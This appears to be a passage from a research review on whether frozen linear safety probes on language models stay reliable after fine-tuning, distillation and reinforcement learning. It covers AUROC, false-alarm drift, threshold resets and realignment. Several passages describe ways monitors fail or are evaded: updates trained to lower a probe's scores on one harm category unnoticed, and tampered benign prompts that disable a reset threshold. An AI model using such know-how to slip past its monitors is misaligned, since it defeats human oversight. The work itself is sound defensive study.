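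### Probe damage without a task score

Duan's benchmark reports no task scores for the adapters, so it cannot show how task accuracy trades off against probe preservation. An adapter that learned its task efficiently would look the same as one that trained for far too long if both did equal damage to the probe. The benchmark also does not show whether a gentler adapter could have learned as much while leaving the probe intact. Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost AUROC, which suggests that much of the damage came from drift in the model's representations.

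No published study of ordinary fine-tuning seems to report both accuracy on the new task and the frozen probe's AUROC for the same runs. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* comes closest, comparing a probe with the model's own answers. The model reads a list of paired words, followed by distracting text, and must then recall the partner of one word. The probe predicts the correct partner from the activations. Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, the model's recall with ten pairs fell from 0.590 to 0.510, and the frozen probe also deteriorated. During supervised fine-tuning of a different model, OLMo-2-7B, recall failures fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials, and a probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953.

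In both cases, the model and the probe improved or deteriorated together, rather than one improving at the other's expense. But these results are weak evidence about the frontier. The code training did not reward recalling word pairs, and the probe was reading the answer to the same question the model had to answer. A harmful-intent probe on a model that is learning to code has no such link to the task. The paper also measures the probe's accuracy rather than its AUROC.

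### Frozen probes on distilled and instruction-tuned models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested frozen probes after much heavier training than fitting a LoRA adapter. The study starts with four base models. Each has two successors: the developer's own instruction-tuned model, and a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, DeepSeek's larger model.

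Tsatsos trained each probe on the base model with XSTest, the dataset Duan used for the refusal-compliance probe. Its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts often share alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Each test used a type of prompt that the probe had not seen in training. Tsatsos also measured how far each successor rotated the "safety direction", which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

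| Base model | AUROC on base model | Successor | Rotation | Frozen AUROC | Refit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
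| | | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The largest loss was 0.011, and five of the eight frozen probes scored higher on the successor than on the base model. On a second set of prompts, which Tsatsos never used for training, scores changed by −0.015 to +0.053. These results make a collapse unlikely, but small losses are less certain. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the confidence interval on XSTest extends to a loss of 0.045, close to Duan's threshold for a big drop, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow.

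The frozen probes did so well partly because the property became easier to read. In all eight successors, a refit probe scored higher than the original probe had on the base model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) similarly finds that probes for whether a statement is true make fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on its base model. This kind of improvement can hide a mismatch between the frozen probe and the fine-tuned model. On the distilled Llama model, the frozen probe scored only 0.011 below its old score but 0.033 below a refit probe.

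The probes may also keep working after fine-tuning partly because they detect alarming words, which are the same whichever model processes them. A classifier given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On the second set of prompts it reached 0.640, while the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 on the base models, so the weakest probe was barely better than the text classifier.

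Probes for other properties have also transferred from base models, though less consistently. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that instruction-tuned models usually refuse, such as the average IQ of people in a given occupation. They gave base versions of Gemma-2 and Yi a neutral sentence naming the occupation and trained linear probes to predict the number the model would give if asked. They then applied the frozen probes to the instruction-tuned versions and compared the predictions with the answers those models gave to jailbreak prompts, which get around refusals.

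For many questions, especially about countries, the base-model probes predicted these answers about as well as probes trained on the instruction-tuned models. They often did much worse for political figures and invented names, although in many of those cases the probes trained on the instruction-tuned models did badly too. The measure was the correlation between predicted and actual numbers. Like AUROC, it does not change if every prediction shifts by the same amount. A poor correlation does not necessarily mean the activations moved, because the instruction-tuned model may give different answers from its base model.

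### Why the results disagree

Duan's probes failed more often than Tsatsos's, which is surprising because distillation on 800,000 samples should disturb a model more than a small adapter. But Tsatsos tested only one kind of property, with the same XSTest prompts that Duan used for the most durable of the four probes. After fine-tuning, that probe had a big drop in at most 12% of cells and no operational failures. The two studies therefore largely agree where they overlap. These results don't show whether Duan's privacy probe would survive distillation.

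The results of Shire and Kim are harder to reconcile with Duan's. They tested probes for harmful prompts on 16 public model updates, and none of their 18 main comparisons met any of Duan's criteria for damage. In Duan's study, the harmfulness probe had a big drop in at least half of the fine-tuned cells. One difference is that Shire and Kim read each probe at a layer selected for it, while Duan counted six fixed layers equally, including any where the probe was weak or fragile. Layer choice alone does not explain every good result, because Tsatsos applied a simpler probe at every layer of every network and found a largest loss of 0.030.

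The effect on a probe also depends on the update, because some kinds of training hardly change the activations. In a preliminary experiment, Tsatsos found that models trained with reinforcement learning alone had activations with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to those of the base models, and the frozen probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. The code training in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* was also reinforcement learning, but it reduced a frozen probe's accuracy by 0.150. Knowing the training method is evidently not enough to predict how a probe will be affected.

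### Why the angle is a poor measure of damage

It is tempting to estimate the damage from the angle between the old direction and the new one. In the two-dimensional example with round clouds, this works, because the frozen AUROC depends only on the angle. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix that describes the spread within each class, the separation that a probe with weights w achieves is

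d(w) = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw),

and for normally distributed classes the AUROC is Φ(d(w)/√2), as before. Turning w towards a direction in which the activations barely vary adds almost nothing to the square root, so the angle can be large and the loss tiny.

For example, if the harmful prompts stay centred on (2, 0) and the benign ones on (−2, 0), but the second coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.1, a probe with weights (1, 1) has an AUROC of 0.998. The original probe, (1, 0), has the same AUROC, though the two are 45 degrees apart. If the standard deviation is 10 instead, turning the original probe by just 10 degrees adds enough irrelevant variation to its scores to lower the AUROC to 0.918.

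High-dimensional activations can also hold several copies of the same signal. Suppose that 100 independent coordinates each have variance 1 and a mean of 0.25 for harmful prompts and −0.25 for benign ones. A probe that adds up the first 50 coordinates has an AUROC of 0.994, and so does one that adds up the last 50, even though the two probes are at right angles, the largest possible angle between two lines. If refitting moved a probe from the first direction to the second, the angle would suggest that the old probe had failed completely when it still worked as well as the new one.

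Something like this seems to happen in the distilled models. The frozen and refit probes' weights were roughly 40 to 48 degrees apart, but their AUROCs differed by only 0.006 to 0.033. Some of that angle may be noise, since two probes trained on the same model can also differ. Tsatsos also compared the results with the round-cloud formula, which predicts that after a rotation by θ, the frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation available to a refit one. For the distilled models, the formula predicted 82% to 86%, and the frozen probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe does not use. The evidence is tentative because the uncertainty for each model is larger than most of these gaps, and in two of the four instruction-tuned models the probe kept slightly less than the formula predicts.

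Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. A rotation of 30 degrees thus appears to be a general effect of this kind of training, not one specific to safety. Across the eight successors, the rotation had no clear relation to how well the frozen probe worked.

Angles are still useful for locating when a model changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) follows a probe for whether a model recognises that it is being tested through the training stages of Olmo models. The base model's direction was about 44 degrees from those of the post-trained stages in the 7B model and 34 degrees in the 32B model. The directions at the three post-trained stages were within 4 degrees of each other. The first post-training step is therefore an obvious place to retest a probe.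 But a 44-degree change could leave a frozen probe's AUROC almost unchanged or bring it close to chance, depending on how the activations vary along the direction in which the probe turned.

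## Can a probe rank examples well and still raise the wrong alarms?

As the earlier example showed, moving every score by the same amount can make a probe's alarms unreliable without changing its AUROC. Low false-alarm rates are especially sensitive to such shifts. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 2.33. If every score rises by 0.5, the rate becomes 3.4%, more than three times the target. With a 5% target, the same shift raises the rate to 12.6%, about two and a half times the target. A wider spread also raises the false-alarm rate. If the standard deviation grows to 1.2 while the mean stays at 0, the 1% rate becomes 2.6%, and if both changes happen together it becomes 6.4%.

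A new threshold can correct a shift in a probe's scores, but it helps much less when the probe's signal has weakened. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) tested both problems on artificial data. Shifting all the scores left the AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. Weakening the signal relative to the noise changed the AUROC by up to 0.13. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of that lost to a weaker signal. Because Varshney constructed both problems, the experiment does not show how often either occurs in real models.

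### False alarms after real updates

Shire and Kim measured the problem in public models of up to 9 billion parameters, using frozen probes for harmful prompts with a 1% false-alarm target. In the first phase, six updates turn a base model, such as Gemma-2-9B or Qwen2.5-7B, into its instruction-tuned version, and a seventh replaces Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. The second phase covers nine updates, nearly all to models that already had some instruction tuning. They tested two of the first-phase updates on two sets of prompts, which brings the total to 18 comparisons. Each result is an average over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it.

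Shire and Kim recorded many of their predictions in advance, but in their own code repository rather than a public registry. Of 107 predictions, 69 held. The researchers class 24 as failed, and at least 16 of those overestimated an effect. The headline counts below were not among the predictions, and Shire and Kim chose the cutoffs for damage after seeing the first scores.

They say that a probe *fails closed* if its false-alarm rate at least doubles, and *fails open* if the rate falls by at least half. In the first phase, eight of the nine comparisons failed closed. In the second, two failed closed and one failed open. These are five of the 18:

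| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 0.396 | 0.791 | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 0.413 | 0.681 | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base | 3.2 | 0.420 | 0.570 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 | 0.365 | 0.978 | 0.973 |
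| OLMo-2-7B, one post-training step | 1.05 | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The probe failed in opposite directions after the two Mistral updates. The first update caused the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% mentioned earlier (the ratio in the table is slightly higher because it averages the ratios from separate divisions). Harmful prompts also scored higher, so the detection rate doubled. At a nearby layer, the share of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts that the probe flagged rose from 5% to 48%. After the second update, scores fell and the probe caught half as many harmful prompts. AUROC fell by about 0.005 in both cases, so an operator could not have used it to detect either failure or tell them apart.

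The difference between the phases does not show that base models are riskier to update. In the first phase, the instruction-tuned models received raw text without their usual chat formatting, and some updates changed the model's configuration as well as its weights. The direction of failure may also depend on which tokens the probe reads. When Shire and Kim read the last token of the formatted prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, three second-phase updates failed open and none failed closed. They also reselected the layer for this test, so the choice of token may not be the only cause.

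### Why an AUROC check misses the damage

An operator who retests a probe after an update has to decide what to measure. Shire and Kim built one check from Duan's AUROC criteria for a big drop and an operational failure. They compared it with a check that uses only stored benign prompts. This second check runs the prompts through both models and estimates how much the false-alarm rate has changed:

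G = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀).

Here T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities afterwards. Φ̄(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution above x. The check flags the update if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier example, where the mean rose to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, G is 6.4.

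Across all layers tested in the first phase, the AUROC rule flagged 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while the estimated-rate check flagged 91.8%. In a separate set of LoRA runs, they flagged 4.3% and 95.9%, respectively. The estimated-rate check correctly cleared 89.8% of the undamaged cases in the public updates and 98.8% in the LoRA runs.

This comparison favours the estimated-rate check, because it estimates the same quantity that defines the damage. The AUROC rule tests only the ranking, and it correctly showed that the ranking had survived. The formula is not essential either, since counting how many stored benign prompts exceed the old threshold found 93.6% of the damaged cases in the public updates and cleared 88.6% of the others.

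The false alarms come from more than a uniform shift in the benign scores. Shire and Kim predicted in advance that changes in the mean and spread of these scores would account for most of the change in the false-alarm rate. In the second phase, a model based on both came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 57 of 63 cases. Many of those cases were easy because the rate had hardly changed. Among the 22 cases with a larger change, the model was that accurate in 17, compared with nine for a version that allowed only the mean to change.

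### More training did not mean more damage

Public updates differ in their training data and the amount of training. To separate the two, Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B v0.1 on either general instructions (Alpaca) or safety data (HH-harmless or PKU-SafeRLHF), for 25, 100 or 400 steps. They predicted that the damage would not decrease with more training.

In the table below, the error factor is how many times too high or too low the false-alarm rate typically was, relative to its 1% target. It is calculated from the average logarithmic error across layers. The last column shows how far the average benign activation moved at layer 12, in standard deviations of the original features.

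| Training data | Steps | Error factor | Change in detection rate, layer 12 | Distance moved, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 1.6 | +0.039 | 28.9 |
| | 100 | 1.4 | +0.034 | 17.5 |
| | 400 | 1.5 | +0.029 | 16.1 |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 13.6 | +0.375 | 59.0 |
| | 100 | 6.7 | +0.220 | 27.2 |
| | 400 | 6.1 | +0.213 | 23.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 10.4 | +0.274 | 51.2 |
| | 100 | 4.6 | +0.105 | 22.3 |
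| | 400 | 4.9 to 7.8 (95% range) | +0.190 | 25.1 |

The prediction was wrong. With every dataset, the error was largest after only 25 steps. The 95% ranges at 25 and 100 steps overlap for Alpaca but not for the two safety datasets. The results also did not support a related prediction that the frozen probe's AUROC loss would grow with the number of steps.

The activations had moved furthest after 25 steps and were closer to their original positions in the longer runs. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each gain on the task reduces probe quality, because a model that kept learning should then have kept damaging the probe. One possible explanation, which Shire and Kim did not test, is that the first steps push all activations in a common direction and later training partly corrects this. If so, stopping early to protect a probe could damage it more than training longer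 would.

But the number of steps is only a rough substitute for progress on the task, and Shire and Kim report no task scores for these adapters. The models may have learned most of what the data could teach them within 25 steps. Each setting also has only one training run, so the 95% ranges reflect the choice of benign prompts, not variation between runs. The longer safety runs still left the false-alarm rate several times too high. The experiment is therefore evidence against harm to the probe that grows with every step, but fine-tuning could still do one-off damage.

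The training data had a much larger effect than the number of steps. One likely reason is that the safety datasets moved benign activations slightly towards the harmful side of the probe, while Alpaca moved them almost at right angles to the probe's direction. The cosine between the movement and the probe's direction was 0.035 to 0.059 for the safety datasets and −0.001 to −0.003 for Alpaca. PKU-SafeRLHF is the fairer comparison with Alpaca because some HH-harmless conversations contained prompts that Shire and Kim also used to test the probe.

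### How much a new threshold can repair

The simplest fix is to run stored benign prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold from their scores. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts, and in all nine first-phase comparisons the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. For the base-to-instruct Mistral update, the new threshold lowered the detection rate from 79.1% to 35.1%, slightly below the 39.6% from before the update, so the apparent gain in detection had come entirely from the alarm going off more easily. On a second set of prompts, detection after the same update was 62.6% with the new threshold, down from 71.3% before it. In the other seven comparisons, detection stayed close to its pre-update level or improved.

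A single reset is less precise than these averages suggest. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate lies near the tenth-highest score, so the true rate varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Smaller samples may not be enough to establish a low false-alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) requires at least 59 independent benign examples to establish a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives 299 examples for a rate below 1%.

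The stored prompts must also resemble the monitor's real traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that thresholds set on curated instructions may not keep their false-alarm rates on real users' prompts. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a threshold meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 18.67% on test data from AgentDojo, a test suite for language-model agents, even though the model had not changed. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

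Resetting the threshold helps less when fine-tuning has also damaged the ranking. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested frozen probes on models after LoRA training on up to 100 harmful examples. One experiment on Llama-3.1-8B used separate sets of prompts to train the probe, reset its threshold and test it. The frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, depending on the layer and training run. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts scored 0.813, nearly as high as the probe's lowest score.

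The researchers reset the threshold using 100 benign prompts and a 5% false-alarm target. Mean balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of benign prompts passed, rose from 0.602 to 0.713. The 95% interval for the gain was 0.091 to 0.130, although at the shallowest layer the interval included zero. The remaining errors are about what one would expect from these AUROCs. If both classes had normally distributed scores with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.824 would catch only 37% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.942 would catch 72%. Changing the threshold to catch more harmful prompts would also raise more false alarms.

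Resetting the threshold sometimes made the probe less accurate. After a harmless fine-tune of the same model, resetting lowered balanced accuracy at all four layers, by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points. In an earlier test that reused the probe's training prompts, it lowered accuracy in four of 12 Llama cases and in some cases at layer 28 of Qwen2.5-14B. This is probably because the threshold is reset to give a particular false-alarm rate rather than the highest accuracy. For two normal distributions with an AUROC of 0.92, a threshold halfway between the means gives a balanced accuracy of 0.841, but a threshold with 5% false alarms gives 0.794. An operator who needs few false alarms may accept the lower accuracy.

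Benign prompts also can't show how the scores of harmful prompts have changed. Shire and Kim demonstrated this with updates trained to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm at a time. For one of the three categories they targeted, detection fell by at least ten percentage points in three of five runs, even after a threshold reset, yet neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated-rate check raised a warning. Testing on held-out, labelled harmful prompts from the targeted categories exposed the failure in all three.

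## Does retraining or realigning the probe restore it?

Retraining usually restores a probe's ranking. In Duan's tests, probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost. Realignment, which needs no new labels, repaired every probe that needed it. After reinforcement learning on code, however, retraining recovered only about half of the loss. A retrained probe's score can also be misleading, because the new probe may detect something other than the property the old one detected.

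### Separating the possible causes

When a frozen probe gets worse, a developer can look for the cause by trying one repair at a time and scoring every version on the same test examples.

| Version | What the developer needs | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, old threshold | Nothing new | The update did no harm |
| Frozen probe, new threshold | Benign prompts | The scores moved but kept their order |
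| Frozen probe after realignment | Both models' activations on the same unlabelled prompts | The activations moved in a way that one map can undo |
| Refit probe | Labelled examples | A linear probe can still read the property |
| Refit probe compared with controls | Shuffled labels and a classifier that sees only the text | The refit probe is not just memorising or spotting words |

Changing the threshold affects only which inputs the probe flags, so it can't raise the AUROC, but realigning or refitting the probe can. If realignment is enough, the activations have probably shifted but still encode the property. If only refitting works, the property is still readable, but the alignment map failed to carry it back to the old coordinates. If refitting also fails, the activations have probably lost the information, although too few labels or a curved boundary between the classes could produce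 the same result.

A realigned probe can't beat the best refit one. Suppose that the map takes a new activation h′ to Ah′ + c, its estimated position in the old coordinates. The frozen probe then computes

w·(Ah′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b).

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the new activations, so refitting could have found it. But realignment can do worse than the frozen probe, because the map is fitted to match activations, not to separate the two classes. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which realignment closed much of the gap between the frozen and refit probes, but sometimes levelled off below the refit probe or fell below the frozen one.

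### Fitting a map without labels

To realign a probe, the developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and records both activations at the same layer and token. The developer doesn't need to know which prompts are harmful. Suppose the activations are two-dimensional, and one prompt's activation moves from (2, 1) to (−1, 2) while another's moves from (−1, 3) to (−3, −1). A 90-degree rotation explains both movements, so the developer can rotate every new activation back by 90 degrees before applying the frozen probe.

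Real maps need many more pairs. With d numbers in each activation, a full affine map has d(d + 1) unknowns and each pair supplies d equations, so at least d + 1 pairs are needed to determine it. For activations with 4,096 entries, that is 4,097 prompts. A common way to manage with fewer is ridge regression, which chooses A and c to minimise

Σ |Ah′ᵢ + c − hᵢ|² + λ|A|²,

where hᵢ and h′ᵢ are the old and new activations for prompt i, |A|² is the sum of the squared entries of A, and λ sets how strongly the fit favours small entries.

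Another option, called Procrustes alignment, allows only rotations and reflections. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) gives the recipe for moving a classifier between two networks. Applied to a probe, the first step is to subtract each model's average activation, μ for the old model and μ′ for the new one. The next is to find the orthogonal matrix Q that brings the new activations as close as possible to the old ones, which a standard matrix factorisation does exactly. If the activations are the rows of the data matrices H and H′, Q minimises the distance between H′Q and H. The adapted probe then has weights and constant

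w′ = Qw and b′ = b + w·μ − w′·μ′.

Without the correction to the constant, every score would be off by the same amount.

If the map is fitted by ridge regression, the realigned probe gives exactly the same scores as a new probe trained by ridge regression, with the same λ, to predict the old probe's scores from the new activations. The old probe in effect supplies the labels, including any mistakes it makes. A developer therefore needs to store only one score per prompt, not the old activations. But someone who has kept neither the scores nor the old model can't realign the probe.

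### Realignment in practice

Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, using prompts outside the test set. Of the 216 cells in the experiment, 105 had not deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111: 51 privacy probes, 27 harmfulness probes, 24 high-stakes probes and nine refusal-compliance probes.

Duan ran two controls on the fitted map. One replaced it with a random rotation, and the other fitted maps to shuffled pairs, which match each new activation with the old activation of a different prompt. Both made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on information about each prompt's activation before the update.

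Duan counted a repair as successful if the probe regained half of the AUROC it had lost or rose above 0.70. This standard was lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.85 to 0.69 and recovered to 0.71 would pass after regaining only an eighth of its loss. The two probes that most often needed repair recovered much more than this. The best realigned privacy probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and the harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951.

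The 98.1% figure for refitting comes from a separate check on 42 cells. It is the median share of the lost AUROC that a retrained probe regained, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would return to about 0.948. Because this is a median, nearly half of the cells could have recovered much less. But together with the realignment results, it is good evidence that the LoRA damage in Duan's benchmark was mostly drift.

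Dingeto found even more complete recovery, though in small models trained on synthetic stories. Frozen probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. An affine map undid this drift in all nine cases, including transfers between models trained from different random starting points. The map needed about 7,000 pairs of activations. Maps restricted to a correction of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost nothing, while corrections of rank 16 to 64 recovered nearly everything. The drift was therefore too complex to describe with a single shift or a few directions, but much simpler than an arbitrary change to 256-dimensional activations. Under a different training objective in the same paper, freshly trained probes also failed, so no map could have helped.

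A map fitted on one kind of text may not work on another. Kumar and colleagues' example showed that fine-tuning can move the representations of some inputs and leave others in place. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues observed this in an early language model in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020). The model's representations changed a lot on text like the fine-tuning data but stayed close to the originals on other text. A developer who fits the map on general prompts could therefore miss most of the drift on prompts that resemble the new task.

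### Realignment can restore the ranking and still spoil the alarms

Duan judged repairs by AUROC, while Shire and Kim also checked the false-alarm rate at the old threshold. With a ridge map, the rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine cases in each of their three groups of updates. With a Procrustes map, it was that far off in six, four and three of the nine cases in the respective groups. AUROC held up after realignment, but in these tests it also held up without realignment, so there was little to repair and realignment could introduce new errors.

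The ridge map may perform poorly because regression predictions vary less than the values they predict. If the map captures 80% of the variation in the benign scores, the standard deviation of the mapped scores falls from 1 to about 0.89, and a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign prompts flags only about 0.5%. Rotations preserve distances and so avoid most of this shrinkage, which is consistent with Procrustes's better results.

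A developer who realigns a probe should choose a new threshold afterwards, using benign prompts run through the new model and the map. If the frozen probe still ranks well, it makes sense to reset only the threshold.

### An incomplete recovery after reinforcement learning

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports a less favourable result for refitting. Reinforcement learning on code lowered the frozen probe's accuracy from 0.864 to 0.714. A refit probe reached 0.792, so refitting recovered only 52% of the lost accuracy.

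The frozen probe's accuracy fell from each checkpoint to the next. The refit probe's accuracy fell less steadily, but its decline is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). That is hard to reconcile with another measurement in the same paper, which showed no detectable trend for a refit probe over the same kind of training.

The paper warns against treating the 52% as drift and the other 48% as lost information. An example shows why this split can mislead. Suppose two classes of activations form round clouds with variance 1, centred on (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so a probe has an AUROC of 0.921. Fine-tuning then halves the distance between the centres and rotates the activations by 60 degrees. Either change alone would halve the separation available to the frozen probe and lower its AUROC to 0.760. Together they lower it to 0.638. A refit probe undoes the rotation and scores 0.760. Subtracting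 these scores would attribute 0.161 of the decline to information loss and only 0.122 to rotation, although either change alone would lower the frozen probe's AUROC by the same amount.

Too few labels or a curved boundary can also lower a refit probe's score, so the fall from 0.864 to 0.792 is a reason to suspect information loss but does not measure it.

This result may also differ from Duan's 98.1% because the task was harder. Duan's probes only had to separate two classes, whereas this one had to pick a word's partner from 25 candidates. Slight blurring could leave two classes distinguishable but still cause confusion between similar candidates. The two studies also used different training methods and models, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible.

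### What the BERT studies showed

BERT, a language model released in 2018, was usually fine-tuned for each new task. In 2020, well before anyone deployed probes as monitors, two groups trained new probes on fine-tuned BERT models to test whether fine-tuning had erased what the model had learned about grammar and meaning.

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, and grammatical parsing. They then used probes to measure eight linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and which phrases refer to the same thing. Fine-tuning lowered 21 of the 24 scores, but by at most 2.9 points out of 100. Thirteen of the 24 changes were no larger than 0.7 points, the typical variation between repeated fine-tuning runs. For comparison, probes on a BERT model with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below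 those on the original.

These models had also learned their tasks. The sentence-pair model was 83.3% accurate, and the question-answering model had an F1 score of 89.2, both in line with published results. So the properties were readable in models with high task accuracy, at least for linguistic properties in a small model. The largest gain, 4.35 points, was for identifying phrases after training on parsing, a closely related task.

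In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) found larger exceptions. They used linear probes on BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews with 93.6% accuracy, but a probe for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped then lost an average of 7.2 percentage points of accuracy in the upper layers, compared with 2.4 in the lower ones. They could not tell whether fine-tuning had removed the word-order information or only made it unreadable to a linear probe.

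The result also depended on which tokens the probe read. Fine-tuning RoBERTa to judge whether sentences are grammatical raised the same word-order probe's score in the upper layers by 5.4 points when the probe read only the first token, but by 1.7 when it averaged over all tokens. After fine-tuning, the first token drew on more of the sentence, which suggests that part of the gain came from information moving between positions. Similar movement could lower the score of a refitted safety probe that reads only the last token of a prompt, because the property would be easier to read from a different token.

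Both studies refitted their probes after fine-tuning, which suited their question of whether the models still contained linguistic information. Neither tested a probe fitted to the original model on the fine-tuned one. The results therefore support the view that ordinary fine-tuning leaves much of a model's information readable, but they don't show how often a monitoring probe would fail if it weren't refitted.

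### What a refit probe might have learned

A refitted probe can score highly even if the model no longer represents the property in any useful sense. The probe may have memorised its training examples or may rely on superficial cues in the prompt's wording.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for memorisation by probes. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. For example, "run" might be labelled "noun" wherever it appeared, even as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

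| Probe for parts of speech | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes score equally well on the real labels. But the large neural network does almost as well on random ones, so its high accuracy is little evidence of how the language model represents grammar. This is a reason to be careful about replacing a failed linear refit with a more flexible probe. The new probe might score better because the information had become nonlinear, or only because it can memorise more.

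Selectivity can also rank two sets of activations differently than accuracy does. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Similarly, a refit probe could keep its accuracy after fine-tuning while relying more on the identity of individual words.

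*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the test, arguing that the control task is unlike natural language because it requires a word such as "love" to be either a noun or a verb everywhere. The best possible model for the task is one that only memorises. High selectivity therefore helps to rule out memorisation of individual words, but not every other shortcut. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, low selectivity is inconclusive because one can't tell whether the probe used irrelevant features.

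Whole prompts need a different control from individual words because a prompt rarely appears twice. If a developer shuffles the labels at random and tests on new prompts, the probe should have an AUROC of about 0.5. A higher score would suggest that the training and test sets share something, such as duplicates or templates. A stricter control shuffles labels only within groups that share an obvious cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this control on probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying works more often for activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average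 AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For a harmful-prompt probe, a developer could similarly shuffle labels among prompts from the same source or template.

A classifier that sees only the text tests for a different shortcut, in which the refit probe relies on individual words. If fine-tuning erased a model's representation of harmful intent, the words themselves would almost certainly still be readable, and a refit probe could score well by learning that "bomb" and "poison" often appear in harmful prompts. In Merchant and colleagues' study, probes that read only BERT's initial word embeddings, before any processing of context, scored 89.9 on coreference. The full model scored 95.7, so most of its score required no understanding of the sentence.

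For this reason, the margin over the text classifier is more informative than the refit score alone. Tsatsos's refit probes all beat the text classifier on XSTest by at least 0.15. The comparison would be especially useful for Duan's privacy probe, because personal details often appear in the text itself.

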